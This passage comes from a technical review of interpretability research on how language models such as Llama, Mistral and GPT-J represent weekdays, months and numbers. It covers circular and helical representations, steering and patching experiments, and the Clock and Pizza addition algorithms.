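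| Task | Accuracy, sum within one cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

The model makes more mistakes on questions that go past December, which suggests that it treats the year as having a beginning and an end. But these questions may also be rarer in the training text, which could explain the mistakes.

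To find where the addition happens, the team used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace of the activations that holds one chosen variable. The search is trained on pairs of prompts, which might include "six months after October" and "two months after April". For this pair, it looks for a subspace whose contents, when copied from the first prompt into the second, make the model answer December, two months after October. If these swaps also work on new pairs, the subspace holds the starting month.

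Such swaps of the starting month, weekday or hour succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of cases when made at the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after this MLP, the starting value was no longer cleanly separable, but the team could swap the answer instead. The pattern was similar for all three calendar tasks and for ordinary addition.

The most convincing experiments copy activations between tasks. When the team copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer February. These transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in every calendar task, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14 or, for reasons that are not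 fully clear, 114. If both answers are counted, the model gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, and the transfer never made it more likely to name a month.

These transfers also separate sums that lead to the same month. "Three months after June" gives 9 and "ten months after November" gives 21, although the answer to both is September. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 are the same point, so what the model computes at layer 18 can't be just a position on that circle. Even when the model answered a question about months incorrectly, the transfer revealed the correct sum 63 per cent of the time, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in converting a large sum back into a month.

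The model uses circles for this addition, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums that could read the result as a position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these probes to change the model's answers to calendar questions. The edits worked on average, but only after they enlarged the radii tenfold, and largely failed on some prompts. They also identified 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the total, that write to these circles. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, and the 28 included the neurons that mattered for months and weekdays.

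The account fits weekdays less well. Patching from weekday questions into addition gave sums that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were day 5. The steering experiments worked best with Saturday as day 0, which would make Monday day 2. The team has no good explanation for either numbering and calls this part of the results "messy". They are confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, but not about how it numbers the days.

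### What remains for the circle to do

Feucht and colleagues' circular probes found a circle throughout the model at the token that names the day or month. At the last token, where the model does the addition, the probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to emerge at layer 18.

The failure of these probes is weak evidence by itself, because they could only use the first five principal components. Those components can miss a circle when other sources of variation are stronger, as happened for Engels and colleagues at the last token of Mistral. The transfers between tasks are much stronger evidence, because they show what the model computes instead of a rotation.

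The model may still use the circle at the day's own token. Feucht and colleagues did not move points around that circle. Engels and colleagues did, and found that its plane was enough to determine the day the model went on to use. The two sets of results are compatible if the model reads the day or month from its position on the circle, turns it into a number for the addition, and turns the sum back into a day or month in the later layers. The model would then use the circle to store its input and perhaps to prepare its answer, and do the arithmetic elsewhere.

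This combined account has gaps. Nobody has traced how a position on the circle becomes a number, and Feucht and colleagues left the conversion of the sum into a month for future work. The two teams also used different models and prompts. Llama 3 8B solved 59 per cent of Engels and colleagues' weekday problems, whereas Llama-3.1-8B solved 92 per cent of a comparable set worded differently. Mistral may add in another way. The study of Llama did not cover questions that count backwards or ask how far apart two months are.

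### The case for a continuous ring

If the day is an angle, angles between two days might represent times such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues tested this with phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected activations from layer 30 of Mistral 7B onto the plane in which the names of the days form a circle. "Very early" moved the point for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. The team took this as a sign that Mistral can place intermediate times on the circle, but the evidence is a plot, which does not show that the model uses these small movements.

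In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each answer, they averaged the layer 28 activations at the last token over all prompts with that answer. They then drew a smooth closed curve, a periodic cubic spline, through the seven averages. To steer the model from one answer to another, they replaced its activation with successive points along this curve, in 50 steps, and compared the result with 50 steps along a straight line.

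Along the curve, the answer changed in calendar order. From Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, which cuts through the interior of the ring, the probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far steering moved the model's output from the distributions it normally produces. They represented each output as eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words, and fitted a second curve through the typical outputs for the seven answers. This curve also forms a ring, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to the neighbours of the correct day. The outputs' average distance from this ring was 0.34 when they steered along the curve of activations and 0.93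 when they steered in a straight line. For months, the figures were 0.36 and 1.09. They also searched for activations that would make the output follow this ring, and the path they found resembled the curve through the centroids more than a straight line.

These results are good evidence that the order of the days matters for the output, but much weaker evidence about what lies between the days. On an ideal circle with seven points, the arc from one point to the next stays within a tenth of the radius of the straight line, so steering along the arc and steering along the line hardly differ until the path passes a third day. A smooth transfer of probability from Monday to Tuesday also does not require a representation of any time between them, since the model might be dividing the probability between the two days.

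### Why steering at layer 2 and at layer 28 gives different pictures

Gupta and colleagues tested directly whether the ring is continuous. They built the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B, but moved along it at layer 2, at the token that names the day. For the main test, they used everyday sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" instead of questions about weekdays, because those questions push the model to output one of seven words, which could by itself make the states look discrete. The names of the days received about 74 per cent of the next-word probability in the arithmetic prompts, compared with 2 per cent at the end of the everyday sentences.

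When Gupta and colleagues moved around the ring at a constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each of the seven days but changed quickly between them.

The team also measured sensitivity across the whole plane, including points off the ring. At each point, they calculated how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 would affect the activation at layer 28. They measured this with the norm of the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the effect of every entry of the earlier activation on every entry of the later one. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day of the week, and the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. This agrees with the earlier finding that the angle of the point determines the day, since a change of radius along a spoke has comparatively little effect.

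The pattern is much stronger for changes along the ring than for changes in all directions together. Llama was 3.71 times as sensitive between the days as at the days themselves for changes along the ring, but only 1.12 times as sensitive for changes in all directions. The same ratios were 6.68 and 1.30 for Mistral 7B, and 1.34 and 1.01 for GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models. The seven steps along the ring are clear in Llama and Mistral, but GPT-2 XL shows only a modest version, and only along the ring.

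Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the answer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so little computation remains after layer 28, and a change in the activation translates almost directly into a change in the scores for the next word. A point halfway between the centroids for Monday and Tuesday will then tend to give both words similar scores, whether or not the model ever produces such a point in normal operation. After a change at layer 2, most of the network is still to come, and later layers can suppress a small departure from Monday and, once the point has moved far enough, amplify its resemblance to Tuesday.

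The two experiments also differed in their prompts and in the token they steered, so depth might not be the only cause of their different results. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated their test on the arithmetic prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering at the weekday token in layer 2 again produced steps, and steering at the last token in layer 28 again produced a smooth change. They couldn't swap the two tokens, because the last token doesn't yet contain the answer at layer 2, and changing the weekday token has no effect by layer 22.

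In a separate measurement that isolated depth, the team kept the intervention at layer 2 and followed its effects through layers 3 to 31. The contrast between the days and the gaps grew with depth. Steering can therefore be smooth near the output even if earlier states are discrete.

The steps could still come from the seven words for the days and not from the internal representation. To check, Gupta and colleagues removed these words from the output by setting their scores to minus infinity. The overall effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Randomly chosen sets of other words showed the same sevenfold pattern. The names of the days therefore account for much of the measured effect but not all of it.

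### Looking for something between the days

Inputs could still fall between the seven days despite the low sensitivity at the days themselves, so the team looked for some that might. They first varied the time of day, using prompts that name a clock time and then a weekday. As Engels and colleagues had found, the time moved the activation slightly around the ring, towards the previous day for early hours and towards the next day for late ones. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring were a continuous scale of time, the hours of one day should have covered most of that gap. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

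Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested whether the model uses the small movement along the ring or the larger one off it to predict the time. They gave it openings such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. Moving the activation at "Wednesday" halfway along the ring to a neighbouring day should shift the prediction by about twelve hours if the scale is continuous, but it shifted it by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A movement of the same length off the ring, along the difference between "late" and "early", shifted the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier, depending on the direction. Since the model does respond to information about time at this token, the lack of effect from moving along the ring is strong evidence that the ring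 does not encode the hour.

Another possibility is that points between two days encode uncertainty about which day is meant. The smooth mixtures of probability in the steering experiment at layer 28 make this plausible. To test it, the team wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the pair of days and the balance between them. If the hypothesis were right, an evenly balanced sentence should land halfway along the arc. Instead, the activations stayed close to the line from the centre to one day or the other, and moved towards the centre. At an even balance, they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence committed to one day.

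Five other ways of expressing the balance, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. The results are clearest for days two or three apart, because the clusters for adjacent days overlap. The team read these activations at the full stop that ends the sentence, but their work on ordinary text showed that the ring becomes much weaker after the weekday. The test therefore shows the ring less directly than the experiments on time of day.

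In the last and broadest search, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a weekday. They used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring and examined the other 32,799. At first, the arcs between the days seemed to be occupied, because the points for each day were scattered with a typical radius of 0.65 ring radii and neighbouring days were only 0.90 ring radii apart.

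A point can end up between Monday and Tuesday because its context shifts every weekday in the same direction, or because the context means something between the two days. To distinguish these cases, the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the average of all seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven distinct clusters, so context mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it.

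This search covers a lot of ordinary text, but it could miss some of the most natural candidates, such as "Monday night", where the time comes after the weekday. A token's activation in these models depends only on that token and the text before it, so the activation at "Monday" cannot reflect the word "night". The experiment on clock times avoids this problem by putting the time first.

### How far the case for discrete states goes

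These tests suggest that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle, rather than points on a continuous ring. The strongest evidence comes from time of day, because it combines a measurement of where the activations lie with an intervention on what the model does. The sensitivity map is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues rely on earlier work in which activations from normal inputs tended to lie in regions of low sensitivity, but they acknowledge that it is not yet clear what causes these regions or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. The high sensitivity between the days might also be partly a product of the spline, since another way of connecting the centroids would pass through different points.

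They question only the arcs of the circle, which researchers drew between the observed points and which the model may never use. The states for the seven days do lie in calendar order, and the interventions by Engels and colleagues still show that a position in the plane can determine the day.

One would also most expect discrete states for a concept like the weekdays, which have seven names and no ordinary words for the values in between. Gupta and colleagues did not test a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, and say that this remains to be done.

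## How was the helix of numbers found?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that three language models represent whole numbers on a generalized helix, with a line for a number's size and circles for its repeating properties, such as the last digit. The models were GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They mostly analyzed GPT-J because its MLPs have a simpler design.

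Kantamneni and Tegmark started with a concept, looked for patterns along the known order of its values, and wrote down an equation for the curve they found. They then tested whether the model used the curve. This was almost the reverse of how Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles, by recognising a shape in a plot without having chosen a concept first.

### Looking for repetition in numerical order

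Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360 and recorded the activation after layer 0, the first layer, because earlier work had found that this layer matters for tasks with numbers. They stacked the activations in numerical order, one row per number, and applied a Fourier transform down the rows:

F_k = Σ h(n)·exp(−2πi·k·n/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

Here h(n) is the activation for the number n, and N is the number of rows. If F_k is large, the activations contain a wave that repeats every N/k numbers. The average of F_k over the 4,096 entries of the activation had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and was also large at many long periods.

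This calculation uses the value of every number. It multiplies the activation for 37 by a factor computed from 37, so the analyst has to know which activation belongs to 37. Shuffling the order of the activations would destroy the peaks, even though every point would stay in the same place in activation space. PCA and clustering by angle depend only on the vectors, so they would give the same result in any order.

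The peaks also depend on how many numbers go into the transform. Kantamneni and Tegmark give the range as 0 to 360, but their matrix had 360 rows, one fewer than that range requires. They preferred 360 because it has many divisors, so the transform includes waves with periods of exactly 2, 5 and 10. When they used 361 rows, the peak at 2 disappeared, probably at least in part because a period of 2 then falls halfway between two of the waves the transform measures. They call this sensitivity a limitation, but kept the period of 2 because later tests suggested that the model uses it.

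They applied PCA to look for a representation of size. Over the full range, the first component had a sharp break at 100, but for the numbers from 0 to 99 alone, it rose roughly linearly. The activations for two numbers were also generally further apart when the numbers differed more, which suggested some structure besides repetition.

### An earlier route through the model's answers

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found these periods by starting at the other end of the model. They trained GPT-2 XL further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it answered 99.74 per cent of unseen questions correctly. They used numbers no larger than 260 so that the sum would not exceed 520, the largest number that GPT-2 XL can write as a single token.

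The team converted the output of each attention layer and each MLP into scores for the possible answers from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, including the correct answer, 108. The attention output in layer 40 favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10, such as 98 and 118. Other outputs mainly favoured numbers close to 108.

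A Fourier transform of these scores, again in numerical order, had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues then examined the model's input embeddings for the number tokens and found peaks at the same periods. They also found similar patterns in the embeddings of other pretrained models.

Starting from the answers made it easier to test whether the waves matter. The team removed either the slow waves or the fast ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both, with the boundary at a period of 10.4. This changed the model's accuracy as follows:

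| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes fit the idea that slow waves carry the approximate size of the answer and fast waves carry its exact position. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was off by amounts like 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6.

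Pretraining on ordinary text seems to produce the periodic embeddings. When the team trained GPT-2 XL only on addition, starting from random values, the peaks did not appear and accuracy reached only 94.44 per cent. GPT-2 small, trained the same way, reached 53.95 per cent, but it reached 100 per cent when the team gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed.

Zhou and colleagues described a set of waves, not a curve, and ran their filtering experiments only on the model they had trained for addition. But they also reported the peaks in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, without training either further. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore had good reason to expect periods of 2, 5 and 10 before they looked.

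### Why the peaks are weak evidence by themselves

The three peaks could all come from a single property, the last digit. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit splits into waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. If a model gave each last digit its own direction at right angles to the others, which may be how the features that Gould and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B are arranged, the peaks at all five periods would be about equally high. Neither team reported a peak at 3.33 when it transformed the representations of the numbers themselves. This suggests that these models use a more selective code, but one has to compare the heights of the peaks to see it.

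A peak can appear without any useful representation of the remainder. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including older word embeddings. It also found them in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, perhaps because people write round numbers more often.

Their mathematical explanation starts by grouping the numbers according to their remainder after division by T. Let μ_r be the average embedding for remainder r, μ the average of all the embeddings, and Φ_T the total strength (the sum of squared sizes) of the waves that repeat every T numbers. If N is a multiple of T, then, with Fu and colleagues' scaling of the transform,

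Φ_T / N = (1/T)·Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖², summed over r from 0 to T − 1

If Φ_T is zero, all the groups have the same average, and no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance. A large Φ_T shows only that the averages differ. The groups may still overlap if the numbers within each group are widely scattered.

The team found an example of this by training several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text. A linear probe reading the last digit from a transformer's embeddings scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of language network, had an even stronger signal at a period of 10, but the probe scored no better than chance. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise call their Fourier analysis preliminary, and their main evidence for the helix comes from the interventions that followed.

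### From the peaks to an equation

The equation they proposed is a version of the generalized helix described earlier:

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) contains nine basis functions of the number a: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods. The matrix C assigns a direction in activation space to each function. C can stretch or tilt the curve, but the nine functions are fixed.

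For the number 37, the circular part works out as follows:

| Period | Remainder of 37 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | −0.685 | 0.729 |

The linear function contributes the value 37. The number 47 has the same angles as 37 on the first three circles, so only the line and the circle with a period of 100 distinguish them. On that circle, neighbouring numbers are just 3.6 degrees apart. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 summary of Feucht and colleagues' study of Llama, suggests that smaller circles help separate neighbours that nearly coincide on the large one.

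The sine with a period of 2, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number a. The "circle" for this period is therefore a pair of opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd. The formula has nine basis functions, but it can use at most eight dimensions for whole numbers.

The peaks suggested periods of 2, 5 and 10 to Kantamneni and Tegmark, and PCA suggested a line. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Subhash Kantamneni adds that it was unclear how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone.

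The researchers added the period of 100 partly because its signal was strong and partly because our number system is base 10. They were wary of the strong waves with long periods, with good reason. A straight line or a sudden break at 100 also produces such waves in a Fourier transform. With 360 rows, the transform also measures periods of 90 and 120 but not exactly 100.

Later evidence supports that guess. In GPT-J, the inputs to the neurons that mattered most for addition varied with the sum mainly at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Feucht and colleagues also recovered a period of 100, among others, in Llama-3.1-8B. They tried every period from 1 to 150 rather than singling out 100 in advance, but they gave the probes the correct sums and specified waves as the pattern to look for. Goodfire acknowledges that it would not have found its addition mechanism without earlier work on periodic number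 representations.

### Fitting the curve and putting it into the model

Kantamneni and Tegmark next fitted the equation to activations from addition problems. They used all 10,000 problems of the form a + b with a and b from 0 to 99, preceded by a short instruction such as "Output ONLY a number." GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent of them correctly.

At each layer, the method takes the activations at the token for a and reduces them to 100 dimensions with PCA. It then uses linear regression to find the matrix that best maps the nine basis functions to these reduced activations, and maps the result back to the full space. Nothing before a in the prompt varies, so the activation at a given layer depends only on the value of a, and the curve has to pass close to 100 points, one for each value.

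A close fit would not show that the model uses the curve, so they tested it by patching. Suppose that the clean problem is 37 + 25 and the corrupted one is 52 + 25. The researchers run the corrupted problem but replace the activation at "52" with the point that the fitted curve gives for 37. If this point contains what the model needs, the score for 62 should rise. They measured

LD = score for a + b with the patch − score for a + b without it

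where a + b is the answer to the clean problem, and averaged the result over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve.

They compared the helix with four alternatives. One patched in the complete activation from the clean problem, which shows how much any replacement at this token can achieve. Another kept only the first nine principal components of that activation. The other two were fitted curves, one with the circles but no line, and one with the powers of a from a to a⁹. The best result at any layer was:

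| What replaces the activation at a | Increase in the score for the clean answer |
|---|---|
| Complete activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix achieves 86 per cent of the effect of the complete activation. It outperforms PCA even though the PCA patch takes nine coordinates from the real activation for 37, while the helix point is computed from the value 37 alone. The directions along which activations vary most are not necessarily the ones that matter for addition.

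The polynomial and the helix have the same number of basis functions, so that number cannot explain the difference between them. A polynomial of degree nine can change direction at most eight times, which is too few to follow the last digit, which runs from 0 to 9 ten times between 0 and 99.

The small gap between the helix and the circles gives less support for calling the curve a "helix", because the line appears to add little once the circles are there. This is perhaps partly because the line and the sine with a period of 100 carry similar information. Their correlation over the numbers from 0 to 99 is −0.78, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their fitted directions were also unusually similar. The patching results therefore support the periodic part of the curve more strongly than its straight part.

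These comparisons do not show that the helix is better than closely related shapes. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later compared several such shapes at the equals sign in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. Their strongest results supported either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a torus.

### Could the formula have fitted anything?

With nine functions and only 100 points, a fit could look good by chance, so Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the curve to 80 per cent of the values of a and patched with the other 20 per cent. The helix and the circles still did better than PCA, so the fitted curve can predict a usable activation for a number left out of the fit.

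They also assigned the values of a to the activations in a random order and fitted the helix again. Patching in this curve had no causal effect. The control shows that the formula is not flexible enough to reproduce every set of 100 activations, and that its success depends on the real order of the numbers. It does not show whether a different set of periods would have worked about as well in the real order.

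In another test, they removed the helix's directions from the activation instead of supplying them. Performance on addition dropped about as much as when they removed the whole activation. The patching experiment shows that the helix is nearly enough to convey the number, and this one suggests that GPT-J has no other adequate copy of it at that token. Both results concern addition. On three of five other tasks, including integer division by 5, the PCA patch did better than the helix, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix formula misses.

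Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar patching results at the token for the number *a*. These results support a shared representation of numbers more strongly than a shared way of adding them, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed.

They used numbers left out of the fit to argue that the curve is continuous. They fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to every number that does not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 into the same space. Each number landed roughly where it should, with 93, for example, falling between 89 and 95. Kantamneni connects this to a criterion that Olah and Jermyn proposed in 2024, under which "midnight on Tuesday" should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday if the days form a continuous feature.

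The test is weaker than that comparison suggests. The number 93 has its own token, just like 92 and 94, so placing it correctly is more like predicting where Wednesday belongs from the other six days. The test shows that the numbers are in a regular order, but not that the model represents anything between 93 and 94. It also left out the smaller circles, on which neighbouring whole numbers are between 36 and 180 degrees apart.

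### Numbers above 99 and numbers in several tokens

The fitted curve covers only inputs from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose this range so that every input and every sum would be a single token in all three models, and also because the first principal component breaks at 100. They took this break as a sign that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space. However, most of the numbers in their Fourier analysis had three digits, so the periods came largely from numbers outside the fitted range.

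The largest number that fits in a single token also depends on the model. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama-3.1-8B up to 999. Gemma-2-9B splits every number into its digits, so it would have to combine them before it could place a two-digit number on a helix.

Later studies found periodic representations under broader conditions. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They trained a probe that matches activations to sine waves and learns their periods, although it still needs the numbers' values as labels. They tested it on numbers it had not seen in training, in passages about subjects such as cooking and medicine. In most cases, it identified the exact number over 90 per cent of the time.

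Their results are also a reason to be cautious about fits to a single prompt template. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on arithmetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary text, while a probe trained on ordinary text worked on both.

Fu and colleagues report that, for numbers that span several tokens, probes could identify remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This extends the evidence for periodic information more than the evidence for a helix, because a probe can read remainders even if they do not lie on a circle.

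## Is the helix how models add, and is it the right shape?

Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed that a model adds two numbers by rotating their helices, much as small networks trained on modular addition seem to rotate points around a circle. This goes further than claiming that a helix describes the number *a* well, and it needs different evidence. Other teams have described numbers in similar models as points on a line, as separate digits, or as the input to a large collection of simple rules.

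### The Clock algorithm in one sum

Take 37 + 25. On the circle with a period of 10, each step of one covers 36 degrees, so 37 sits at 252 degrees and 25 at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees after a full turn, the place of every number that ends in 2. The other circles work in the same way:

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Combined angle | What it reveals about the answer |
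|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves a remainder of 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | It ends in 62 |

All four periods divide 100, so 62 and 162 fall at the same point on every circle. Only the linear part of the helix can rule out 162.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It is harder for a network than it looks, because the network stores a position as a cosine and a sine, not as an angle. To add two angles α and β, it has to multiply:

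cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

For 252 and 180 degrees, these formulas give 0.309 and 0.951, which are the coordinates of 72 degrees.

### What each part of GPT-J contributes

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

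To test the copying step, the researchers ranked all 448 attention heads by their effect on the answer. Patching 20 of them achieved 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching them all. The researchers then replaced the outputs of these 20 heads with fitted helices. Eleven heads could only pass the helices for *a* and *b* to later layers, five could only write the helix for the answer directly to the scores, and four could do both. This simplified version kept almost 80 per cent of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs.

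For the combining step, a helix for *a* + *b* was fitted to the activation at the last token. At some layers, patching in this fit, which has nine basis functions, worked better than patching in 27 principal components. Across MLPs 14 to 18, the outputs increasingly resembled the helix for the sum and influenced the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the resemblance weakened and the MLPs affected the scores more directly.

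Individual neurons show the same division. GPT-J answered 80 per cent of the prompts correctly when the researchers held all but about 1 per cent of its neurons at their average values. The periodic inputs to the remaining neurons depended mainly on *a* and *b* in layers 14 to 18, and mainly on the sum in later layers. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75 per cent of the neurons' performance.

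This is good evidence that GPT-J begins with a periodic representation of each number and ends with one of their sum. The evidence for rotation is much weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplications in the model. They inferred the Clock algorithm from the MLPs' inputs and outputs. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

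### A different algorithm with the same circles

Zhong and colleagues showed that networks that represent their inputs on circles can add them in different ways. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention weights fixed in advance. Both kinds arranged the numbers on circles. The network they examined with ordinary attention behaved as the Clock predicts, but the one with fixed attention used a procedure they called the Pizza, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

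The last digits of 37 and 25 illustrate this. On a circle of ten digits, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180, so their midpoint lies inside the circle at 216 degrees. The midpoint of 8 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies on the opposite side, at 36 degrees. All pairs whose sum ends in 2 have midpoints on this one line through the centre. Pairs whose sum ends in 3 have midpoints on another line, 18 degrees away. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. This requires an absolute value, which an MLP can compute easily, but no multiplication of the two inputs.

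The Pizza algorithm fails when the two digits are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then always the centre. For example, 2 and 7 have the same midpoint as 3 and 8, although one sum ends in 9 and the other in 1. A network can compensate by using several circles that put different numbers opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent.

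This weakness distinguishes the two algorithms. In the Pizza, the score for the correct answer contains the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where p is the modulus and k is the frequency of the circle. The score therefore depends on the difference between the inputs a and b, whereas in the Clock it does not. For single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

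The Pizza also produces a circle for *a* + *b*, with the same angles as the Clock but a radius that changes with the distance between *a* and *b*. The helix for the sum in GPT-J is therefore compatible with either algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat this helix as compelling evidence for the Clock, though they accept that a model may combine several methods and cite the Pizza as a reason for caution. They did not check whether the score for the correct sum depends on *a* − *b*, which would be a more direct test.

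### Tasks on which the helix does worse than PCA

If the helix captured everything GPT-J represents about a number, it should work for any task that involves the number. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's five patching tests beyond addition, the largest increase in the score for the correct answer at any layer was:

| Task | Complete activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
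| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix works about as well for subtraction as for addition. For division by 5, it does no better than a polynomial, which suggests that its circles contribute little there. The answers increase steadily with *a*, from 0 to 19, so the approximate size of *a* may matter more than its last digit.

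The equation x − a = 0 is the most revealing case, because the model only has to repeat *a*. The helix recovers 68 per cent of the complete activation's effect, and PCA recovers 71 per cent. GPT-J seems to use information about the number that neither nine-coordinate description captures, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did not identify it.

### A line, a helix or a circle for each digit

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on three models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families to predict the logarithm of numbers two to ten digits long. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1 per cent of them. Over such a wide range, a probe can achieve a high correlation from the number of digits alone, and at the earliest layer the predictions did mostly follow length. When the team pushed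 activations along the probe's direction, Mistral 7B gave a larger answer in up to 73 per cent of cases. They did not test whether the push could produce a particular answer.

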